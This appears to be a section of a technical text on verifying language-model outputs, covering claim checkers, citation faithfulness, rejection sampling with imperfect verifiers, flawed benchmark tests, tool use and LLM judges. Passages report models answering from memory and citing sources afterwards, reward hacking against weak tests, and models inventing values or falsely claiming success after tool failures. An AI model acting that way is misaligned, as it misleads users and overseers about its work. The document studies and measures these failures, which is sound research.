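Developers can also ask a general language model whether a source supports a claim. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with Qwen-2.5-32B. Their system splits an answer into claims and computes

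P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

from the probabilities that the model gives to the two replies. It flags a claim as unsupported if the result is below 0.5. The researchers compared these decisions with human annotations for 6,921 claims.

| Human annotation | Checker accepts | Checker flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 4,166 | 1,549 | 5,715 |
| Unsupported | 171 | 1,035 | 1,206 |

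The checker flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims, a recall of 0.858. It flagged 2,584 claims in total, so its precision was 0.401. As a verifier, it accepts 73% of supported claims (its true-positive rate) and 14% of unsupported ones (its false-positive rate). Removing every claim it flags would raise the share of supported claims from 83% to 96%, but would also remove more than a quarter of the supported ones.

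The checker's flags would be right less often on better answers. These claims came from answers that another detector had already marked as suspect, so unsupported claims were common. If only 5% of claims were unsupported and the checker's two rates stayed the same, about 14% of its flags would be right. The counts are also approximate, because the researchers matched their claims to passages that annotators had marked in the original answers.

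A system then has to decide what to do with a flagged claim. One answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the possible prison term. Deleting the claim loses the supported half, while having a model rewrite it as "She could face 15 years in prison" keeps that half but may introduce a new error.

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deleting unsupported content with rewriting it, using 916 answers. Deletion left 64% of the text and rewriting left 80%, but all three judge models flagged unsupported content more often after rewriting. After deletion, the share of answers flagged was 54%, 65% or 95%, depending on the judge model. The system also edited 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had found free of unsupported content.

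### Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can be correct even if the model answered from memory and looked for a source afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalization. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and it has retrieved one document that states this and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model already knew the answer and matched the word "Berlin" to the documents, it might cite either one. When it cites the first, the answer looks the same as one based on that document.

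They define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the document is among those the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document causally affected the statement.

Other researchers often use "faithful" for the second condition alone. A system that writes an answer first and searches for sources later cannot produce faithful citations in this sense, while one that retrieves documents first and cites them as it writes can, but is not guaranteed to. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their experiments were post-rationalized.

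Testing the third condition requires an intervention, such as removing the document and generating the answer again. If the answer changes, the document probably mattered. If it stays the same, the document may still have mattered, because the model may have used it the first time and its memory the second.

Post-rationalization may do no harm to a reader who checks one sentence, because a passage can support the sentence whether the model found it before or after writing the sentence. It matters more to someone who wants to predict how the system will behave on other questions, since a model that answers from memory may keep giving an old answer after its documents change. It also matters in law and medicine. Wallat and colleagues point out that documents in these fields can be too complex for a simple check of support, so people rely more on the system having used them properly.

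### Quotations copied by software

Software can guarantee that a quotation is exact by not letting the model write it. The model outputs a pointer, such as "document 2, characters 140 to 210", and the software copies those characters from its stored version of the document. Anthropic's Citations API returns pointers at this level of detail, as Onweller and colleagues note. Alternatively, the model writes the quotation, and the software rejects it if the document doesn't contain the same string.

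If the stored document is a faithful copy of the source and the software works correctly, the source exists and contains every quotation the software prints, word for word. The passage may still not support the sentence beside it, because the model selects the passage and writes the sentence.

An exact quotation can reverse the meaning of its source. From the sentence "Many people wrongly believe that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania", a pointer can select only "Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania". Requiring whole sentences would prevent this error, but it would not help if the source listed common mistakes under a heading, each in its own sentence.

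Hirsch and colleagues measured how often extraction removes context that a reader needs. Their judge found this problem in 3.8% of 189 snippets from AI-Q and 6.4% of 110 from MS-Agent, both of which are agents that select text from one page at a time.

A quotation chosen because it shares words with a claim can be about something else. One repair method that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested replaces an unsupported claim with the source fragment that overlaps it most. In a restaurant description, it replaced a claim about the "classy and casual" ambiance with a sentence from the source that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming".

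Copied text can still improve later steps. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator snippets from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes, the share of sentences with adequate support rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 tasks. That gain is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. The share of citations that were relevant to their sentences rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised support by about the same amount, to 69.6%.

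## Sampling many answers and keeping one that passes a check

When an answer fails a check, a system can delete or rewrite the faulty part, or it can discard the whole answer and sample another. Discarding and resampling is called rejection sampling, and it works with any checker of complete answers, not only with a grammar.

### With a perfect checker

If the checker accepts every valid answer and nothing else, the accepted answers follow the model's distribution conditioned on validity, as with a grammar. In the Tanzania example at temperature 1, the valid answers are "Dodoma" (0.30) and "I don't know" (0.05), so the system returns "Dodoma" 86% of the time and "I don't know" 14% of the time. If each sample passes with probability p, the system needs 1/p samples on average, or about 2.9 here.

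A perfect checker guarantees that every answer the system returns is valid, but not that the system returns one. At temperature 0 the model in the example names Dar es Salaam every time, and the loop never ends. In practice, a system abstains after N samples fail the check. If the samples are independent and each is right with probability p, the probability that at least one of them is right, called the coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 30%, ten samples give a coverage of 97%. If p is 1%, ten samples give 10%, and reaching 95% takes about 300.

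### With a checker that makes mistakes

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a checker that sometimes errs. For a given question, let p be the probability that a sample is right, τ the checker's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. A sample is both right and accepted with probability a = τp. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p), so the checker accepts a sample with total probability

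s = τp + f(1 − p)

Of the accepted samples, a share a/s is right. The checker accepts at least one of N samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. The system therefore returns a right answer with probability

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The formula holds whether the system returns the first accepted answer or picks an accepted answer at random. As N grows, S_N rises toward a/s, the precision ceiling.

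The table applies the formula to a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.3 | Success, p = 0.3 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Success, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 3% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 100 | over 99% | 79% | 63% | 8.3% |

With a single sample, the checker lowers success from 30% to 27%, because it rejects some correct answers and the system has no other sample to return. Iyengar found this effect in data from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, where filtering a single attempt through a language model used as a checker cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

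The ceiling is 79% for the easier question and only 8% for the harder one, although the checker's error rates are the same. In 1,000 samples for the easier question, the checker accepts 270 of the 300 right answers and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. For the harder question, it accepts 9 of the 10 right answers and 99 of the 990 wrong ones. In terms of odds, the relation is

odds that an accepted answer is right = p/(1 − p) × τ/f

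Passing this checker multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by nine in both cases, but the harder question starts from odds of 1 to 99. To reach the same 79% on the harder question, the checker would have to accept about 0.24% of wrong answers instead of 10%.

If the checker never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), the ceiling is 100% for any τ above zero, and rejecting right answers only increases the number of samples needed. If it sometimes accepts one (f > 0), some returned answers are wrong no matter how many samples the system draws. With p = 0.01 and 100 samples, the imperfect checker almost always accepts an answer, and eleven out of twelve returned answers are wrong. With a perfect checker, the system would return the right answer 63% of the time and otherwise abstain.

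The formula assumes that the samples for a question are independent, so near-duplicate answers can make it inaccurate. It also applies to one question at a time, so using a success rate averaged over many questions can mislead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. Iyengar calculates 61% from the rates for individual problems. The coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

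### Coverage rises while selection stalls

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 answers to each of those 128 problems. Coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with all 10,000. They also tried three ways of picking an answer without knowing which was right:

- majority voting, which takes the most common final answer;
- taking the answer with the highest score from a reward model, a model trained to rate answers;
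- a vote weighted by those scores.

Over the same range of samples, the largest improvement any of these methods made was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Using the same samples, Iyengar puts majority voting at about 43%.

Majority voting stops improving because extra samples only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often. In the Tanzania example, that answer is Dar es Salaam. In effect, majority voting lowers the temperature over final answers to zero. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of majority voting converges to a limit set by the model's distribution, and that weighting the votes by a reward model's scores raises the limit if the reward model scores right answers higher on average.

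These figures come from a small, old model, and the gap may be quite different for current ones. Coverage also counts lucky guesses because it is based only on the final answer. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier, grade-school problems and found it sound in 96.

When software can test each answer, higher coverage raises the measured success rate. With 250 attempts per issue, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 56% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, up from 15.9% with one attempt. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the same tests both selected and graded the solutions, so a wrong program that passed would have counted as a success.

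### Unit tests as the checker

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, avoided this problem by using one set of tests to select programs and a larger set to grade them. They selected programs with the unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks. Each task has a few of these tests, which run a program on given inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A program counted as correct if it passed the task's tests in the extended suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. In one task, for example, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also cut off their decimals, and it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

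The researchers generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, using models that ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt, so those models could not match GPT-4o by resampling, however many programs they generated. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks they analyzed, more than 10% of passing programs were wrong.

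They then penalized errors. A right program earned 1 point, finding no passing program earned 0, and a wrong program that passed lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. They simulated up to 200 attempts per task, stopping at the first program that passed. Computation carried no penalty, so only the penalty for errors could make an extra attempt lower the expected score.

The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts, even though the attempts are independent. This happened because tasks fall mostly into an easy group and a hard group, and the easy ones pass early, leaving mostly hard tasks for later attempts. The table below is calculated from the paper's estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a rate of 13%. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones.

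| Attempt | Tasks still open | Hard tasks among them | Right programs among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | over 99% | 38% |

If a right program earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, another attempt is worthwhile only when more than c/(1 + c) of the programs that pass at that attempt are right. The penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers on benchmarks have the same break-even point. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, and the system should stop after two attempts. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%, and it should stop after one. With a penalty of 8, the threshold is 89%, and it should not try at all.

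In the simulations with real programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong program, it was at most five for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was low, the best number was much higher for some models, because the share of wrong programs rose only slowly for the Code Llama and Command families. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference between model families.

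They also do not estimate how much harm an undetected bug does, so the best number of samples for a real project remains unknown. Their checker was a set of human-written tests with no false negatives. Many projects have no such tests for new code and would have to generate them.

### Which models fool the tests more often

Iyengar reports a result that seems to contradict this one. On HumanEval+, wrong programs from stronger models passed the original tests more often, with pass rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and this rate was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+.

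The two papers use the name "false positive rate" for different probabilities:

- Stroebl and colleagues measure P(wrong | passed), the share of passing programs that are wrong. It equals one minus the precision.
- Iyengar measures P(passed | wrong), the share of wrong programs that pass. This is f in the formula.

P(wrong | passed) also depends on how often a model writes wrong programs. The example below uses Iyengar's two values of f and assumes that the weak model is correct 10% of the time, the strong model 90%, and that every correct program passes.

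| In 10,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong and passed | 135 | 310 |
| P(passed given wrong) | 1.5% | 31% |
| P(wrong given passed) | 12% | 3.3% |

The strong model's wrong programs pass about twenty times as often, but it writes far fewer wrong programs, so its passing programs are more reliable. Its f is probably high because strong models rarely make the gross errors that a short test suite catches, so most of their errors are subtle.

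Someone who upgrades the model therefore has to measure the checker again. In the example, using the weak model's f of 1.5% for the strong model would predict that 0.17% of passing programs are wrong, but the actual share is 3.3%.

A checker that gives a score can be partly adapted to each model by adjusting the threshold for passing, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't have. Iyengar compared two Llama 3.1 models using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. After the thresholds were adjusted so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, this happened under only 9, about what chance would produce.

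### Better checkers

The ceiling depends only on p and the ratio τ/f, so one way to raise it is to improve the checker. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) varies checker strength on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using artificial checkers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If these checkers accepted every right program, the formula would give ceilings of 36%, 46% and 63% for p = 0.3, so more than a third of the answers accepted by even the strongest checker would be wrong.

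Training can produce better checkers for some tasks. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge proofs written in ordinary language. Given 48 candidate proofs for each of 18 competition problems, the trained model picked better ones than the original model did. Other work adds tools that filter out wrong answers. *T1* (2025) proves, for a toy model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, that a less noisy checker always makes the selected answer more likely to be right.

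Checking each step of an answer as the model writes it might save samples, but *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* notes that seemingly harmless errors in a learned step checker can compound into catastrophic failures over the course of an answer.

If a checker gives scores, the user can choose the threshold for accepting an answer. Suppose a strict threshold accepts 50% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, while the lenient threshold accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, as before.

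| Threshold | Ceiling, p = 0.3 | Average samples | Ceiling, p = 0.01 | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 79% | 2.9 | 8% | 9.3 |
| Strict | 96% | 6.4 | 34% | 67 |

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out this tradeoff in general. Plotting τ against f for every threshold gives the checker's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For a given question, the curve and p together determine the accuracy of rejection sampling at every budget. As the threshold becomes stricter, f approaches zero and τ/f approaches the slope of the curve at its starting point. That slope sets the highest accuracy that extra sampling can approach. If some threshold rejects every wrong answer and still accepts some right ones, accuracy at that threshold is 100%.

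Best-of-N, which draws a fixed number of samples and returns the one with the highest score, has the same limit. Rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples if the checker's ROC curve is concave. Best-of-N is easier to run in parallel and uses a predictable amount of compute.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the limit cannot be inferred from accuracy at small budgets. A small budget requires a lenient threshold, so accuracy there depends on the opposite end of the curve. In their experiment on grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good checkers when the system drew few samples, but their performance differed noticeably as it drew more.

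Measuring a checker's error rates on labelled examples can give better forecasts of the success rate at larger sampling budgets than extending a trend. With a simulated checker and 32 labelled samples per problem, Iyengar's formula was off by 1.9 percentage points on average for budgets up to 8,192 samples, while a power law fitted to the same samples was off by 7.6. With real tests on programming problems, the formula's advantage was under one point, and for best-of-N on SWE-bench Verified the power law did better.

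Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, add a limit on how far the distribution of returned answers may depart from the model's own. They compare an imperfect checker with the best distribution that the limit allows. As the limit loosens, the shortfall first grows, because the best allowed distribution improves faster than an imperfect checker can follow. It can then shrink, but only if the checker accepts no more answers than are right, and finally it levels off at

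(1 − p) × (1 − p(τ − f)/s)

With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this is 0.21, which matches the 79% ceiling (1 − 0.21 = 0.79). So the two analyses agree when the limit is loose.

The same ceiling may apply to training. Developers often use reinforcement learning to reward a model for answers that a checker accepts and penalize it for moving away from the original model. Dorner and colleagues prove that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal trained model produces the same distribution as rejection sampling with that checker. Such a model needs one sample instead of many, but the same proportion of its answers are false positives.

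### Better samples and adaptive budgets

The other way to raise the ceiling is to raise p. With the lenient checker, raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 nearly doubles the ceiling, from 8% to 16%. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses the checker's detailed judgments of the first answers to generate new candidates, then selects again. The new candidates depend on the old ones, so the formula for independent samples no longer applies directly.

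A system can also adapt its budget to the question. Under the formula, once the checker has accepted an answer, further samples cannot raise the chance of returning a right one, so the system can stop. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with a budget of 256 units per problem, where one sample from a model with 8 billion parameters uses about one unit. Stopping at the first accepted program saved a quarter of the budget and lowered the share of problems solved from 15.3% to 15.2%. Using the saved units on unsolved problems raised it to 16.0%. The gain is small because none of the models tested ever solves most of these problems.

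The best threshold also depends on the budget. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar's planning method used no checker for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one from four attempts onward. The method chooses these settings from a small labelled sample, so they are reliable only if that sample represents the questions and models used in deployment.

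## Tests, calculators and databases as checkers

For code, the usual checker is a test suite, which accepts a program if it gives the expected output for every test input. A pass establishes only that the program gave those outputs for those inputs, on that machine, with those versions of the language and its libraries. Establishing that the program is correct for other inputs would take a proof.

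Take a one-line Python function that should decide whether a year is a leap year:

`def is_leap(year): return year % 4 == 0`

| Input | Expected output | Actual output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | True | True | pass |
| 2023 | False | False | pass |
| 2000 | True | True | pass |
| 1900 | False | True | fail |

A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so the function is wrong for three years in every 400. Testing 100 years picked at random would miss the error 47% of the time (0.9925¹⁰⁰), but a tester who knew the rule about centuries could expose it with one test.

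### Wrong expected values

A suite can also pair the right inputs with the wrong answers. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, for compatibility with an older spreadsheet program. If the tester copied the expected values from Excel, the faulty function would pass and a correct one would fail.

Such errors are common in benchmarks in which a model must turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The grader runs the model's query and compares the result with that of a reference query written by a person. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had experts audit two of these benchmarks with the help of an AI agent. They found an error in the question, the reference query or the background notes for 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of the 121 they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow.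 One reference query passed latitude before longitude to a function that takes longitude first. *SALUS* (2026), another audit of BIRD, describes a reference query that returns only one account even when several meet the question's condition.

Jin and colleagues corrected 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 systems on them. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% accuracy and from seventh place to first. The original grader had been marking many of CHESS's correct queries wrong.

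### Tests stricter than the task

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

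| Finding | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions the description does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious flaw | 56 | 40.6% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the description, so a correct solution that names the function something else fails. In another, the original programmer fixed three issues together, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

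OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so flaws are probably less common in the rest of the benchmark. The 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

The audit also found that some passes came from memory. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these involved the software library Django, and its tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a past Django release.

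OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. In 9.4% of the tasks, the problem human reviewers named most often was tests that check too little, so the benchmark accepts some incomplete programs in addition to rejecting correct ones.

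### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

A program that behaves correctly may still be unusable to the people who maintain it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code and some did not fix the issue.

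That estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human changes that their projects had already merged. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, grades changes by the maintainer's standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how maintainers of open-source projects wrote the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The criteria combine several kinds of check:

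- ordinary tests of behavior;
- a run of the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail;
- limits on which files the model may change and by how much;
- a language model's review of the code's quality.

In one task, a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, must print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. Printing every line through `LOG_WARNING()` would produce the same output, so no test of behavior can distinguish the two versions. The model's version fails the maintainer's criteria because if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` prints, only the first line of the warning would move.

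Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps this method but uses larger tasks with 43% more blocking criteria, which are the ones a maintainer would insist on. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Some criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

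These criteria come closer than tests alone to what users want from code, but checking them is somewhat less certain. A test gives the same result each time if the program and its environment are fixed, whereas a language model reviewing code quality can approve bad code or reject good code.

### When the tests come from the model that wrote the code

New code often has no tests, so a system may ask the model to write them too. If the task description contains a mistake, the model can repeat it in both the program and the tests. Suppose a user asks for the smallest number in a list and wrongly adds that the list is always sorted. The model may write a program that returns the first number and then test it only on sorted lists. The program passes every test but returns 3 instead of 1 for the list [3, 1, 2].

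He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verification Trap*, using five code models and three benchmarks. They gave each model the original task, the task with a true but irrelevant sentence added, and the task with a false premise added, such as that the input is sorted. The hidden tests used for grading were the same for all three versions. For each version, the model wrote 64 programs, and a selector returned the one that passed the largest share of tests written from the same prompt.

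A task counts as a trap if at least one of the 64 programs is correct but the selector returns a wrong one. The trap rate is the share of tasks for which this happens. Some traps occur even with the original prompt, so the researchers measure the effect of the false premise as

Δ_trap = trap rate with the false premise − trap rate with the original prompt

With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the trap rate rose from 4.7% to 12.0%, and the share of tasks for which the system returned a correct program fell from 85.8% to 72.0%. Across all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the trap rate rose by 4.3 percentage points and the share of correct results fell by 8.4. The trap rate rose in every combination, although only four of the increases were individually statistically significant.

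The false premise also changed the tests. For the same model, the share of unsorted list inputs fell from 41% to 22%, while the irrelevant sentence had almost no effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the programs fixed and removed the premise only from the prompt for writing tests. This lowered the trap rate by 2.9 to 7.9 points, depending on which model wrote the tests, so part of the damage came from the tests.

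Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 helped little. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the trap rate did not change on HumanEval+ and fell by 2.6 points on MBPP, where the false premise had raised it by 8.4 points. He and colleagues attribute this to the extra tests coming from the same prompt and sharing its blind spot. In the example above, testing with 30 sorted lists reveals no more than testing with 5.

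But missing inputs probably don't explain everything. With the false premise, a third of the 7B model's list inputs on HumanEval+ were still unsorted, so thirty tests should often include several unsorted lists. The share of unsorted inputs, combined with two other simple counts, was also barely better than chance at predicting which tasks were traps. Wrong expected values in the generated tests could also contribute, though the study does not measure them separately.

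Evidence from outside the shared prompt helped more than extra tests. For the 7B model on HumanEval+, extra tests raised the share of correct results from 77.0% to 78.0%, while a separate check of each program's robustness, which did not rely on the false premise, raised it to 81.8%. The researchers inserted the false premises themselves, so the experiment does not estimate how often real users supply them.

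### Training against a flawed check

When developers reward a model in training for outputs that pass a flawed check, the model also learns to produce the wrong outputs that the check accepts. A model trained on a weak test suite may learn to write programs that handle only the tested inputs. Its score then rises without a matching rise in quality, which is called reward hacking. Checks that reject correct outputs also do harm. For example, a test that requires one function name trains the model to avoid correct programs that use another.

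### Asking a calculator or a database

For arithmetic and recorded facts, a system can let a tool compute the answer. The model turns the question into a query, the tool runs it, and the model reports the result. Suppose a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount and a user asks for the original price. If the model sends the calculator 80 × 1.2, the calculator correctly returns 96, but that isn't the original price. The right query is 80 ÷ 0.8, which gives 100.

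The tool can also check an answer the model has already written, by recomputing a figure and comparing it with the model's. This still requires a correct query, and the comparison can also fail. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) point out in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that a rule-based check may treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

Several studies measure the steps separately. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool. The tool's results were chosen to contradict what a model would probably remember, so a model that answered from memory would give a different value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what Gemini 2.5 Flash reports when a tool returns nothing usable. A response counted as dishonest if it presented a value the tool had not supplied,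 repeated unusable data as the answer, or gave a false reason for declining to answer.

| Step | Failure | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the tool | The model answers without it | 11.8–28.5% across 19 models (Soni) |
| Writing the query | The query gives the wrong result | 19% for the best of 16 systems on 100 corrected questions (Jin and colleagues) |
| Reporting a good result | The model does not use the result | 0.7–30.4% across 19 models (Soni) |
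| Reporting a good result | The model adds invented data | 0.1–2.4% across 19 models (Soni) |
| Reporting a failure marked as an error | Dishonest response | 0% (Sethi and colleagues) |
| Reporting a failure marked as a success | Dishonest response | 3.5–45.3%, depending on the type of failure (Sethi and colleagues) |

The rates come from different models and tasks, so multiplying them would not give the error rate of any real system. Llama 3.1 8B, an old, small model, had the highest rate of ignoring a result. Without the two Llama models, that rate ranges from 0.7% to 5.5%, and skipping the tool is the larger problem. The best model, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly in 86% of cases.

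Accuracy at writing queries depends heavily on the benchmark. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports 96.5% and 97.6% on two parts of Spider, an easier benchmark, after removing questions with faulty references. The first figure is somewhat flattering, because the system had failed 183 of the 245 faulty questions found in that part. The paper's audit of the questions also found that stray spaces in one database's text fields made many reference queries fail, since a database runs queries on its data exactly as stored, including any errors.

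How the tool presents its failure strongly affects whether the model reports it honestly. When the tool returned the status "error", Gemini always reported the problem honestly. When it returned the status "ok" with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of responses were dishonest. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed different stages of tool use in seven models, and altered tool output was also the main weakness there.

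In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 22.8% of responses from six models claimed a success that had not happened, even though the models could see that a tool had failed. This rate is probably higher than the 0% because many of the prompts pressed the model for an answer. Among the three newer models, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options and close to zero when the request was neutral.

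In both studies, requiring the model to answer in a set format greatly reduced the problem. Sethi and colleagues told the model to write whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering, which cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. Zhu and colleagues required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, and false claims of success fell to 0.8%. They tested only cases where the tool had failed, so a model using this format might also report failure when a tool has worked.

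Software can remove part of the reporting problem by printing the tool's value directly, as it can with quotations. The printed value is correct if the tool and its data are correct and the query matches the question. A user who can read the query can check that it matches, but the tool's output doesn't reveal a mismatch.

### Returning criticisms until a plan passes

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed a design that uses more than a checker's verdict, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). It works as a loop:

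1. A language model proposes a plan, such as a series of moves for restacking blocks.
2. External checkers examine it. One of them, a program called VAL, simulates the moves using a domain model, a formal list of the actions available, what each requires and what it changes.
3. If a checker finds a fault, the software sends the model a criticism, for example that the third move is impossible because another block is on top, and asks for a new plan.
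4. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan or the system runs out of attempts.

Every plan the system returns is valid if the domain model is correct and the checkers are sound and cover every requirement. The system may still fail to find a plan.

GPT-4 alone had solved about a third of the block-stacking problems in the group's earlier tests. With up to 15 rounds of criticism from the checker, it solved 82% of them and 70% of a set of delivery problems. When the researchers disguised the block problems by renaming the objects and actions, it solved only about 10%. The checker rejected bad plans as well as before, but success still depended on the model proposing a good one, which it rarely did.

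These results are now mostly out of date as a measure of what models can do. Later in 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview, with no external checker, solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary block problems and 52.8% of disguised ones. But the guarantee from an external checker does not depend on the model, and an unchecked plan from a stronger model still lacks it.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati also tested which part of the loop matters in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024). Performance fell sharply when GPT-4 criticized its own answers and rose when a sound external checker criticized them. Asking again after each rejection, without passing on the criticism, kept most of the gain, so what the criticism said mattered less than whether the verdict was reliable.

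Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model draft the domain model and that human experts correct it. No later check will catch an omission that remains in the domain model. If the domain model for a delivery problem leaves out the capacity of the trucks, VAL accepts a plan that loads forty crates onto a truck with room for twenty, and the loop ends with that plan.

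## Language models as judges of other outputs

No test suite or simulator can check a legal summary, a proof in ordinary language or an answer about an obscure person. To check such outputs automatically, developers usually ask a language model to judge them.

The software puts the question and the candidate answer into a prompt and asks whether the answer is correct. The judge model replies with a verdict or a score, often after writing out some reasoning. Developers use four main arrangements:

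- self-checking, in which the model that wrote the answer also judges it;
- a separate judge, which is a different and often stronger model;
- a panel, in which several judges vote;
- a reward model, which developers train on labelled answers to output a score.

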